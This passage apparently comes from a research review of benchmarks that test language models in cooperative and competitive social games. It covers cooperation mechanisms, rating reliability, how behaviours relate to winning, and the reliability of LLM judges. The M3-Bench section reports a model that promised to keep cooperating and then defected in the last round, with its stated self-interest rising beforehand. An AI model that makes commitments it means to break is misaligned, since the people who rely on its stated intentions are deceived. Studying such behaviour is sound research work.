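| Reputation (longer record) | 0.227 | Not calculated |
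| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation restored the most cooperation, and reputation the least. The order of the top three is less certain because the reported margins for mediation overlap with those for both contracts and repetition. Each combination of models played each game only three times.

The last column comes from a simulation in which each model's behaviour stays fixed but models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to the most successful ones. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, selection favours models that cooperate with each other.

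The researchers prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms except the simpler version of reputation, for which they prove a slightly weaker result. So the large differences between the mechanisms must come mostly from how the models use them. Reputation works only if a good record earns better treatment, but the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives, while a record has to be interpreted. He also cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism. A reputation system in which players first agreed on what counts as bad behaviour might do better.

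Even with contracts, models differed in how much of the joint gain they kept. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A group of agents can therefore get most of the available gain while some of them, and presumably the people they work for, get much less than others.

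### The incentives compared

The table describes the incentives within each game. "Betrayal" means breaking an agreement or exploiting another player's cooperation. If the table lists a joint gain for a game, a ranking based only on which player got more would not measure it.

| Game | What it rewards | Can all players gain? | Does betrayal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, played once | A player's own points | Yes | Yes |
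| CoopEval with a mediator or contract | A player's own points | Yes | Not if the proposal is a good one |
| Concordia's five settings | A character's own score | Yes | Sometimes at first, but it usually lowers earnings later |
| *Welfare Diplomacy* | Welfare points | Yes | Sometimes, against a disarmed neighbour |
| COMPACT: Tragedy of the Commons | The player's total catch | Yes | At first, but it shrinks the stock |
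| COMPACT: Coalition | A share of the coalition's benefits | Depends on the payoffs | Yes, if another group offers more |
| COMPACT: HUPI | Picking the highest unique number | Slightly, by taking turns | Seldom, since matching numbers cancel |
| COMPACT: Scheduler | The value of the agreed option to the player | Yes | No, because without agreement everyone does worst |
| COMPACT: Survivor | Being the last player alive | No | Yes, if well timed |
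| Agent Island | Winning the jury's vote | No | Yes, unless it costs too many jury votes |
| SocialGym: Dead Last | A share of 100 points, if all three finalists propose the same split | Only the finalists | Before the final, but not during it |
| SocialGym: Bargaining | Having more tokens than the other player | In tokens, but not in rank | Players can't make promises |
| SocialGym: Sheriff of Nottingham | Having more gold than the others | In gold, but not in rank | Sometimes, for a Sheriff who agrees to a bribe and then inspects |
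| SocialGym: Werewolves | A win for the player's team | No | Yes, against the other team |
| Six-party construction negotiation | Reaching a deal that passes | Yes | Greed earns a party more points but can prevent a deal |
| CalBench | A low total cost for the group | Yes | No |
| *Cooperate to Compete* | Being first to conquer two regions | No | Yes, if well timed |

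## Do these games measure anything beyond general capability?

Even if a ranking ignores joint gains, the models at the top may be especially good at dealing with others, or they may just be more capable overall. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes with the rules, keeps better track of who said what, and works out more of the consequences of a move. If general capability explains the results, researchers could give the models a written exam instead, which is far cheaper.

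To show that these games measure a distinct social ability, the same models would have to do well across different social games, and tests of knowledge and reasoning would have to fail to explain the differences between models. Both conditions are necessary because general capability could also produce consistent results, and unexplained differences could come from chance or from a habit that happens to suit the rules of one game. For example, if two models got the same score on every exam but one beat the other in Coalition, Scheduler and Werewolves, neither general capability nor a knack for one game could explain the result.

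### Consistency in the COMPACT arena

Shoresh and colleagues gave each of their eight models an overall rating and a separate rating for each game:

| Model | Overall | Coalition | HUPI | Scheduler | Survivor | Tragedy of the Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1603 | 1680 | 1647 | 1539 | 1566 | 1686 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1551 | 1516 | 1573 | 1645 | 1479 | 1594 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1523 | 1556 | 1536 | 1541 | 1477 | 1529 |
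| Kimi-K2 | 1514 | 1588 | 1443 | 1556 | 1536 | 1462 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1488 | 1479 | 1581 | 1474 | 1424 | 1469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1462 | 1479 | 1403 | 1472 | 1446 | 1472 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1435 | 1411 | 1410 | 1403 | 1423 | 1464 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 1420 | 1409 | 1362 | 1459 | 1396 | 1396 |

The average rating differs from game to game, so ratings are comparable only within a column. GPT-5 leads overall and in four of the five games, but in Scheduler it comes fourth, 106 points behind Qwen3-235B. That gap gives Qwen3-235B a 65 per cent chance of outscoring GPT-5. GPT-OSS 20B is fifth overall but second in HUPI. Each game accounts for only about a fifth of the 928 matches, so some of these exceptions to the overall ranking may be due to chance.

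Shoresh and colleagues measured how well a single rating predicts which agent outscores the other, to find out how much that rating explains. They used the AUC (area under the curve). If one comparison that the first-named agent won and one that the first-named agent lost are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the prediction gave the first-named agent a better chance in the win than in the loss. Guessing gives 0.5, and a prediction that always ranks wins above losses gives 1.

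For example, suppose the first-named agent's predicted chances of winning were 0.7 and 0.5 in two comparisons it won, and 0.6 and 0.3 in two it lost. The win has the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairs of a win and a loss (0.7 against 0.6, 0.7 against 0.3, and 0.5 against 0.3), so the AUC is 0.75.

| What the prediction uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| One overall rating per model | 0.67 |
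| The overall rating and an adjustment for each game | 0.69 |
| One to seven latent skills per model, which count differently in each game | 0.67–0.70 |

Researchers infer latent skills from the results instead of measuring them directly. A prediction using several latent skills did not do clearly better than one using a single rating. It should have if the arena tested several separate abilities, such as bargaining and bluffing.

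Even correct ratings couldn't achieve an AUC much above 0.67 when the models are this close in skill. If the overall ratings were exactly right and every pair of models met equally often, the AUC would be about 0.64, because the weaker model often wins.

The rankings in individual games also mostly match the overall ranking. Shoresh and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau is 0.68, so a typical game reverses about one pair of models in six. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each game contributes to the overall ranking. Comparing the games with each other instead, using the ratings in the table, gives an average of about 0.54, which means that the rankings from two games typically put nearly one pair in four in opposite orders.

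Shoresh and colleagues conclude that a single factor of social intelligence modestly separates the models. Their results are better evidence for a single factor than for its being social, because differences in general capability would produce much the same ratings. GPT-OSS 120B is rated higher than GPT-OSS 20B in four of the five games, and Qwen3-235B is rated higher than Qwen3-30B in all five. They don't compare the ratings with exam scores, so they can't tell whether equally capable models would still differ. With only eight models, they could also have missed a second skill that mattered in just one game.

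### Playing without conversation

When Shoresh and colleagues reran the games without messages, the differences between the models became much smaller. They say this makes them more confident that the games measure aspects of social intelligence and not only analytic skill.

General capability matters more when the players can talk. To negotiate well in Coalition, a model has to work out what it could get from another partner, keep several conversations separate, and write clear offers. A model that reasons and writes better would therefore gain an advantage from conversation, even if there were no social ability separate from general capability.

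Differences can also shrink because nobody does well. In the earlier example, three players who must choose a day without talking agree only once in twelve attempts, so they would nearly always tie on zero, however skilled they were.

He and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this experiment, replaying four SocialGym games without the discussion phase but with the same models, seats, roles and starting positions. Without discussion, every model did poorly in Dead Last, where the three finalists share the prize only if they all propose the same split. The share of finals that ended in agreement fell from 40 per cent to 2, so no model won often enough to stand out.

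In Werewolves, removing discussion reduced the range of the ratings from 725 points to 232 but hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.91). Discussion therefore mostly enlarged differences that were already there, as one would expect if the same general capability helps with both talking and voting.

He and colleagues also tested whether players benefit from the discussion itself or just from writing out their thoughts before they vote. In a third version of Werewolves, each player got a private turn to reason instead of a turn to speak. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96 per cent of games with discussion, 30 per cent without it, and 22 per cent with private reasoning. So the villagers needed to hear from each other, partly because the Seer could not otherwise share what it had learned about other players' roles. Without discussion, villagers other than the Seer voted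 for a Werewolf 40 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had voted at random.

This rules out extra thinking time as the explanation, but not general capability. A villager who hears the Seer's report still has to understand it, check it against the earlier votes and decide whether to believe it. A better experiment would compare models with equal exam scores. If they played equally well without messages but differed consistently once they could talk, the difference would be hard to attribute to general capability.

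### Comparison with exam scores

The most direct evidence comes from SocialGym, because He and colleagues compared its ratings with the models' scores on several other tests, including two of general knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They used rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The table also shows the *split-half reliability* of each ranking. To calculate this, He and colleagues randomly divided the matches in two, ranked the models on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, correcting for the smaller amount of data in each half.

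| Games | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Correlation with the overall rating | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 competitive games | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Normal-form | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Bluffing | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Economic | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

(He and colleagues don't give the MMLU-Pro figures for social-strategy and bluffing games. The figures here come from the ratings and exam scores that they published.)

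The overall rating ranks models much as an exam would. It correlates with GPQA scores at 0.75, while the correlation for the economic games is −0.09.

However, ten models are too few for precise estimates. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a rank correlation below about 0.65 can't be distinguished from zero. The 95 per cent interval for the overall correlation of 0.79 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.95, and the one for the economic games runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. Success in economic games might therefore be unrelated to general capability or depend on it quite a lot.

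The models also vary widely in general capability, with MMLU-Pro scores from 41 to 83 per cent. Over such a range, almost any two tests that require careful reading will correlate, so the correlation of 0.79 doesn't mean that an exam can predict which of two equally advanced models will play better.

### The games that reorder the models

In three of the five game families, the models rank quite differently than they do overall. Gemma3-4B comes third in the bluffing games, while Gemma3-27B, a much larger model from the same company, comes last. In the normal-form games, Gemma3-4B is second and Gemma3-12B is last, 166 points behind it. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, is second in the economic games.

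Noise alone is unlikely to explain why the correlation between the models' order in the economic games and their overall order is only 0.04. If the true order in the economic games were the same as the overall order, the unreliability of the data would lower the correlation only to about 0.82 (the square root of 0.68). The exact order still means little, because He and colleagues could clearly separate only GPT-5-mini from the others. The other nine models were within 64 points of each other.

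The ranking in the social-strategy games is even less reliable, at 0.55. By the same calculation, its correlations should not exceed about 0.74, so luck probably contributed to its correlation of 0.91 with MMLU-Pro.

The normal-form, bluffing and economic games thus show differences that exam scores don't explain well, but their ratings correlate only weakly with each other. In the published ratings, the correlation is about 0.45 between normal-form and bluffing games, 0.27 between normal-form and economic games, and 0.31 between bluffing and economic games. None of these can be distinguished from zero. Hidden-role and social-strategy games correlate much more strongly, at 0.88, but their rankings also follow exam scores. No group of games in SocialGym clearly shows both consistency and independence from general capability.

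Some of the reordering may come from inclinations rather than abilities. In CoopEval's one-off dilemmas, most models defected whether or not they reasoned at length. A model can also rank first because its weaknesses happen to suit the rules, as Qwen3-1.7B does in Insider. The players ask yes-or-no questions to discover a secret word. One of them, the Insider, already knows the word and has to help the group find it without being noticed. Qwen3-1.7B's questions get a "yes" only 16 per cent of the time, compared with at least 39 per cent for every other model. The Insider therefore usually has to say the word, which gives the Insider away. Qwen3-1.7B's side catches the Insider in 76 per cent of the games where somebody finds the word, while GPT-5-mini's side, which asks better questions, catches it in 26 per cent.

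### Theory of mind and keeping secrets

SocialGym's overall rating also correlates with tests of theory of mind, at 0.89 for ToMBench and 0.83 for FANToM. Both tests use multiple-choice questions about what characters know and believe. They may themselves partly measure general capability, since the same ten models' ToMBench scores correlate at about 0.83 with their MMLU-Pro scores. Their correlations with SocialGym are therefore not clear evidence that it measures social skill.

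Keeping secrets is a better candidate for a separate ability. In Chameleon, every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word and has to give a clue that proves they know it without revealing it to the Chameleon. In Spyfall, every player except the Spy knows a location and has to avoid naming it. Models' rates of keeping the secret correlated with their FANToM scores at 0.85 in Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall, but with their MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores at only 0.34 to 0.51.

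Secret keeping therefore has some of both kinds of evidence, although with ten models the gap between the correlations could be partly due to chance. The models are also not independent cases. Six often named the location in Spyfall, including all four from Alibaba's Qwen family, while Google's two larger Gemma models did not, so part of the correlation may be a difference between the two companies' models.

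*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim from weaker evidence, concluding that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or nearly unrelated to it. The evidence comes from trained annotators who compared 15 models' replies in role-played scenes, such as a meeting between two former colleagues, one much more successful than the other.

Wang and colleagues base this claim on a few pairs of models, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that score about equally on technical tests but get different ratings from annotators. Such pairs are relevant evidence, but a few chosen examples can't establish a general pattern, and smaller models still came last, as technical tests would predict. The correlation between technical scores and annotators' ratings across all 15 models would be much better evidence.

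### Do lessons from one game help in another?

If models can learn a general social skill from experience, practice at one game should help in others. He and colleagues tested this with more of the self-written strategy guides that helped GPT-5-mini in Werewolves. They added a second model, Qwen3-32B, and two more hidden-role games, Spyfall and Resistance. As before, one side played with a guide in its prompt against copies of the same model without one.

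The table shows the average change in Elo rating over the three games, with 95 per cent intervals.

| What the model learned from | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The game it was about to play | +51 (16 to 90) | +22 (−9 to 55) |
| All three games | −25 (−64 to 16) | −21 (−69 to 16) |
| Only the other two games | −13 (−51 to 24) | −45 (−88 to −7) |
| No games, just its prior knowledge | −17 (−53 to 19) | −18 (−59 to 24) |

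Only GPT-5-mini clearly improved, and only with a guide to the same game. Most of its gain came from Werewolves, with little change in Spyfall or Resistance. Qwen3-32B did worse with advice from the other two games than with none. Revising the guide after further games didn't help, since later versions of GPT-5-mini's guide were worth between 0 and 19 points.

Because all three games involve finding or hiding secret opponents, this failure to transfer suggests that the models learned tricks for one game rather than general social skills. But He and colleagues tested written advice, and people also learn a lot about dealing with others that they couldn't write down. Training the models, which the experiment did not do, might have a broader effect.

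Bad advice can greatly change a result while general capability stays the same. In another version, GPT-5-mini wrote its guides from the rules alone and revised them twice. Its advice for the two Spies in Resistance was to sabotage every mission they were both on, which exposed them both. The Spies won one game in 60, compared with a third of games without a guide.

Training can have an even larger effect than a guide. *MINDGAMES* reports that an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, came first in the open division for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, beating an entry that used GPT-5. General capability didn't decide that ranking, but the agent's team had used reinforcement learning to train the model on those same games, so the result isn't evidence of a social ability that would carry over to other games.

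### Winning through other players' errors

In MindGames, agents rose in the Secret Mafia ranking by outlasting others that made errors, so some results reflect neither social skill nor strategy. Half of the games in the final stage contained at least one error, such as an attempt to protect a player who was already out. A player could try again after an invalid move, but a second one in a row could eliminate the player or end the game.

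The top agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129 of them. The program corrected most of these errors, so they did no harm. But an opponent forfeited in 61 games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, which left little time to deceive or detect anyone.

The organisers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a high rank probably reflects other players' failures if more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the games that end early typically stop before half their normal length. Secret Mafia meets both conditions.

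The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, probably because its moves are simple and because the program replaced every unreadable move with cooperation. This replacement prevents forfeits, but it also counts an agent that writes nonsense as cooperative.

Formatting errors can also make a social game look more like a test of general capability than it otherwise would. In SocialGym, the share of replies that the program couldn't use as written ranged from 0.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 11.1 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B. Badly formatted answers therefore lowered the smallest models' ratings somewhat, which probably raised the correlation between the ratings and exam scores.

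### Failing at navigation

In *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent can fail before its social skill matters. The game is based on *Among Us*. Crewmates carry out tasks around a map while hidden impostors sabotage the work and kill them. The players periodically vote on whom to remove, but they can't talk, so they must identify the impostors from behaviour alone.

Shindo and colleagues first ran the game with seven crewmates and no impostors. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model, completed only about half of its tasks. Agents walked back and forth between the same places, turned on the spot, or kept opening doors without going through them. A crew that navigates this badly would usually lose to any impostors, even if it were good at judging other players.

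To separate the two skills, Shindo and colleagues added a *planning oracle*, a program that finds the shortest route and suggests the next action. With the oracle, GPT-OSS-120B completed all of its tasks. They then ran a league with the oracle on, with one model playing five crewmates and another playing two impostors. Crewmates voted for an impostor 29.9 per cent of the time, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from random voting, since two of the six other players are impostors.

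The models couldn't identify the impostors even with the oracle, so researchers can't blame these failures on navigation. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but because every model was close to chance, the results can't show whether some have more social ability than others.

The league's ratings separate the models but are a poor guide to social reasoning. Impostors won about 93 per cent of games, which Shindo and colleagues attribute to crewmates running out of time even with the oracle's help. GPT-OSS-120B has the highest rating as a crew, but it also follows the suggested routes best, so it may have earned that rating by finishing its tasks.

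It is also unclear how much the crewmates could have deduced. A crewmate that never saw a killing or an act of sabotage would have to guess, however well it reasoned. Shindo and colleagues could test this by giving the same observations to human players, or to a program that uses every available clue. If they also voted at about chance level, that would show that the observations contain too little evidence for the models to do better.

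## Which behaviours go with success?

A rating doesn't show how a model wins. GPT-OSS-120B may have led SocialGrid's ratings by finishing its tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B does well at Insider partly because it asks poor questions. Some researchers therefore also measure what agents do during play and check which behaviours go with winning.

### Seven measures of play

In the COMPACT arena, Shoresh and colleagues scored the players on seven measures:

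| Measure | What it describes | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | How well a player foresees the others' moves | Its predictions compared with their moves |
| Predictability | How well the others foresee its moves | Their predictions compared with its moves |
| Influence | How much its messages affect the others | LLM judge, 0 to 3 |
| Amenability | How much the others' messages affect it | LLM judge, 0 to 3 |
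| Assertiveness | How much its moves cost the others | Its moves |
| Planning | How far ahead it reasons, and how accurately | LLM judge, 0 to 3 |
| Learning | Whether it draws the right lessons from earlier rounds | LLM judge, 0 to 3 |

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To rate influence, it reads the players' conversations in a round, followed by their private reasoning and decisions. It rates how much each conversation affected each of the two players, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (decisively). To rate planning and learning, it reads one player's observations, reasoning and moves from a whole game.

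The definition of assertiveness depends on the game. In Tragedy of the Commons, it is the share of the available fish a player takes, so catching 30 of 100 tonnes scores 0.3. In Survivor, it is the share of ammunition a player fires at others in a turn. In HUPI, it is the number a player picks divided by the maximum.

### Does a model behave the same way in every game?

If the measures describe the models and not just the situations, a model's profile of scores should look similar from game to game. Shoresh and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each of the 20 game types and correlated the profiles:

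| Profiles compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One model in different games | 0.27 |
| Different models in the same game | −0.05 |
| One model in the same game type with different background stories | 0.39 |
| One model with different background stories, averaged over all games | 0.80 |

Each model has some behavioural tendencies of its own, but a correlation of 0.27 is weak, so a model's profile in Coalition is a poor predictor of its profile in Scheduler. Kimi-K2 (0.56) and Qwen3-235B (0.48) were much more consistent than the average.

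The correlation of −0.05 between models is weak evidence that they behave differently. The seven measures use different scales, which would probably make any two models look alike on raw scores, so each score was probably expressed as a difference from the average across models. These differences tend to cancel out, which puts the correlation near zero even if the models behave much alike.

Changing the story, for example from cowboys to pirates, had little effect on a model's overall profile. The lower figure for single game types may reflect noise more than the story, since each type had only about 46 matches, split between two stories. Splitting the matches that share a story into two halves and correlating them would measure the noise.

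### Predicting who scores more

Shoresh and colleagues then tested whether the measures could predict which of two players in a match scored more. They used logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and adds up the differences between the players:

log-odds that A outscores B = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score)

In an invented example, influence has a weight of 0.8, player A's influence averages 2, player B's averages 1, and the two are equal on everything else. A's odds of outscoring B are then e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a 69 per cent chance.

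A regression could score well just by identifying GPT-5 from its behaviour and predicting that it wins. To prevent this, the researchers left two models out of each fit and tested the predictions on comparisons involving those two. The average AUC was 0.75, or 0.82 when each game had its own weights, compared with 0.67 for the overall ratings.

That comparison favours the behavioural measures, because they describe the same match whose result they predict. Similarly, the number of shots each football team took is a better guide to who won than the league table, but it isn't available before the match.

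Adding the models' identities to the regression raised the AUC to 0.77 and 0.84. Shoresh and colleagues conclude that the models have a little social ability that the seven measures miss. But they tested this version on random matches, which is easier than testing it on unfamiliar models, so the gain of 0.02 may come from the easier test.

Influence and predictability had the largest weights, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and prediction accuracy had the smallest. Amenability had a negative weight, so players swayed by others tended to score lower. Assertiveness mattered in every game but helped in some and hurt in others, so using one set of weights for all games partly hid its importance.

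### What the weights mean

Shoresh and colleagues suggest that talking, influencing events and adapting may work better than overthinking. The regression can't establish this, since it shows only which behaviours accompany a higher score.

Predictability and prediction accuracy are also hard to separate. In a two-player match, A's predictability is B's accuracy. If A foresees 80 per cent of B's moves and B foresees 60 per cent of A's, A is 20 points ahead on accuracy and 20 points behind on predictability. A regression result could therefore mean either that being predictable helps or that predicting well hurts. Influence and amenability have the same problem. Matches with more players can separate the measures, because each player's scores then also depend on different opponents.

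Some behaviour measures overlap with the result. In Tragedy of the Commons, a player's payoff is its total catch and its assertiveness is the share of the fish it takes, so the more assertive of two players will usually have caught more. In Scheduler, persuading another player to accept its favourite day raises both a player's influence rating and its payoff. Part of the AUC of 0.82 therefore comes from this overlap.

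Predictability may also result from success. Players who have made a deal know what to expect from each other, while a player left out has no agreed move for anyone to predict. A predictable player may be honest, or it may just do the same thing every round.

Understanding others may still help a player succeed, despite the small weight on prediction accuracy. If all eight models predicted about equally well, accuracy couldn't explain why one beat another, however much they all relied on it. A better test would change one behaviour at a time. Researchers could secretly show one player the others' moves before it chooses, or have it announce its own moves truthfully, and see whether it scores more.

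### Leading votes and keeping promises

In SocialGym, He and colleagues measure influence without needing a judge to decide who persuaded whom. Players in Survivor and Dead Last often call on the others to vote somebody out, and the next vote shows whether the others followed the call. On average, 65 per cent of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. After GPT-5-mini's first call against a player, the figure was 74 per cent, and that player went out 69 per cent of the time.

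GPT-5-mini was also the most reliable ally. After declaring an alliance with a player, it spared that player in its next vote 98 per cent of the time, compared with 79 to 92 per cent for the other models and 73 per cent for random voting. GPT-5-mini also has the highest rating in these two games, which fits COMPACT's finding that influence and predictability go with success.

This is only an association, because a player may call for a vote against somebody the others already wanted to remove. Strong models also switched to someone else's call when their own lost support, whereas weak models tended to vote for players nobody had named. In COMPACT, giving way to others was associated with lower scores, but it can be sensible in a majority vote.

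Adapting to others also helped in Undercover. In this game, most players have one secret word, a minority have a similar one, and nobody knows which side they are on. In one match, GPT-4o's players had "telescope" and GPT-5-mini's had "microscope". After somebody mentioned an observatory, a GPT-5-mini player said it would take its object to an observatory to study the sky, and its side went on to win. GPT-5-mini was the only model that switched to describing the majority's word when in the minority. Minority players who switched went out in the first round 19 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those who kept describing their own word.

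In the card-trading game Bohnanza, the number of trades a player made was unrelated to how many coins it finished with (rank correlation 0.05), and 76 per cent of swaps helped neither player. GPT-5-mini earned the most coins because it got more cards it could use.

### Giving the secret away

The strongest models still make basic mistakes. In Chameleon, where a clue should hint at the secret word without revealing it, five of the ten models gave the word itself. Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game, including one in the weather category where all four of its players answered "sleet".

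GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did this, but they named the word in the discussion afterwards, GPT-5-mini in 70 per cent of games and GPT-4o in 96 per cent. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then explained that all four pointed to rugby. He et al. suggest that the models reveal the word to justify their suspicions, by showing how well each clue fits it.

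Naming the secret word in discussion hurts the other players, because a Chameleon they have caught still gets to guess it. Excluding games where a clue had already given the word away, the caught Chameleon guessed correctly 63 per cent of the time if somebody had named the word in discussion and 15 per cent if nobody had.

The prompt may be part of the reason the models give away the secret. It lists the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but contains no warning that the Chameleon can read the others' messages. A careful player should work this out, but rerunning the game with a warning would show whether the models can't keep a secret or just hadn't realised the Chameleon could see it.

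In Spyfall, six models named the secret location in 19 to 82 per cent of their games. These figures include some games in which the Spy named the location first and another player repeated it. Without those games, the range is 11 to 78 per cent.

### Finding hidden opponents

He and colleagues also measured how often players in the majority voted for a hidden opponent. Resistance has no such vote, so its figure is the share of proposed teams without a Spy. The table shows percentages for the two highest-rated models and the four smallest. An asterisk marks results that are not reliably better than chance.

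| Model | Werewolves | Undercover | Spyfall | Chameleon | Insider | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 99 | 60 | 82 | 27* | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 88 | 64 | 57 | 48 | 54 |
| Gemma3-4B | 36* | 40* | 60 | 6* | 44 | 31* |
| Qwen3-4B | 37* | 55 | 41* | 24* | 23* | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35* | 46* | 32* | 28* | 19* | 22* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16* | 38* | 31* | 20* | 75 | 19* |
| Chance | 39–43 | 33–44 | 36–39 | 25 | 25 | 18–26 |

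Each of the four smallest models did no better than chance in at least four of the six games. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o beat chance in all six.

Qwen3-1.7B did much worse than random in Werewolves, so an asterisk doesn't mean that a model votes at random. Its score may be so low because a vote for a dead player counts as wrong. As a Werewolf, it also cast 36 per cent of its votes against its own partner, which GPT-5-mini never did. These errors look more like failures to follow the game than to judge character.

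The strong models voted more accurately as evidence built up. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in Werewolves rose from 73 per cent on the first day to 86 per cent on the second, while Gemma3-4B's fell from 42 to 16 per cent, although the 16 per cent figure covers only 25 votes. In these games, then, working out what others are hiding goes with success. This doesn't contradict COMPACT, which has no secret teams and in which players predict the next move rather than whose side somebody is on.

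### Actions, reasons and messages

Votes and moves don't reveal whether an agent cooperates because it values cooperation or because it is waiting for a better moment to defect. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these motives apart by scoring 11 models and 50 people on their actions, stated reasons and messages. The benchmark has 24 games in four levels, from one-off dilemmas to games with private information, such as Werewolf and a simple form of poker.

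A program scores the actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges the reasons and the messages. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the program gives equal weight to six things: cooperation, retaliation, forgiveness, payoff, not defecting in the last rounds, and not switching back and forth. The action score therefore measures good conduct as well as payoff.

The table gives average scores out of 100 at the fourth level. Speciale is a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length.

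| Player | Actions | Reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The judge gave models that reason at length the best marks for their reasons and some of the worst for their messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". It is clearest in the two DeepSeek models. Speciale scores 18 points higher than the other on reasons and 17 points lower on messages, but only 2 points higher on actions. Reasoning that the judge rated higher barely improved play, much as planning had little weight in COMPACT.

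Xie and colleagues also conclude that people are much more consistent than models across the three views. Their scores support this for the models that reason at length, but not for the best of the others, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At every level, each of these two models has average scores across the three views that are closer together than people's. Averages can hide mismatches in single games, and in poker people were more consistent than either model. But similar scores are weak evidence of consistency, since an agent could score well on all three views by defecting skilfully, reasoning well about defecting and promising cooperation persuasively.

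The human scores have other problems. The participant data listed in the paper include moves, payoffs, response times and chat, but no written reasons, so it is unclear how the judge could have scored the participants' reasoning. The participants also earned an hourly wage regardless of their points, while the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff.

One match shows what the three views can add. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the tenth was the last. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. The judge's scores, again out of 100, changed well before that:

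| Kimi's scores | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others in its reasons | 88 | 71 | 28 |
| Self-interest in its reasons | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Strength of commitment in its messages | 79 | 55 | 22 |

The judge sees only the history up to the round it is scoring, so knowledge of the later defection can't explain the higher self-interest scores in rounds 4 to 9. In another example, an agent promised in round 9, "I will keep cooperating to the end", then defected in round 10. Counting cooperative moves would make both agents look trustworthy until the last round.

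In game theory, defecting in the last round is also the best choice for a player who wants only points, which was the goal set in the prompt. Kimi's reasons may therefore show that it was following instructions, not hiding bad intentions. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's written reasons don't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision.

### How reliable are the judges?

Many of these findings depend on LLM judges, which the researchers have tested in different ways. Shoresh and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen3 Max, repeat 25,847 of GPT-5 mini's ratings. The two judges agreed exactly on 54 per cent and were within one point on 81 per cent. They differed by at least two points on the other 19 per cent, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 3. The average difference of 0.69 implies that they gave opposite extremes about 4 per cent of the time.

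Two judges who picked among the four ratings at random, using each equally often, would agree 25 per cent of the time. The real judges agreed more often, but chance agreement would also be higher if both favoured the same one or two ratings. The agreement figures combine different measures, so they don't rule out that planning had a small weight only because the judges rated it less reliably than influence.

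Two judges can also share a bias. Both come from companies whose models take the top three places in the arena. If GPT-5 mini gives higher ratings to reasoning that resembles its own, it may rate GPT-5 highly for learning, and learning would then appear to correlate with winning. Shoresh and colleagues plan to compare the ratings with human ones.

M3-Bench's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is also one of the players and has the highest message score in the table above. Xie and colleagues ran the judge five times on each item and combined the answers, which reduces random errors but not bias. They report strong agreement between the judge and three human experts on 200 matches, and no significant favouritism towards a company's own models. The gap between reasoning and communication also appeared with a different judge.

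Both benchmarks show the judge the move that followed the reasoning or conversation it is rating. A judge that sees a player take advice may rate the advice as influential even if the player had already decided on that move. COMPACT's judge can also see how a plan turned out before rating it, although planning's small weight suggests that the judge didn't simply give winners higher marks.

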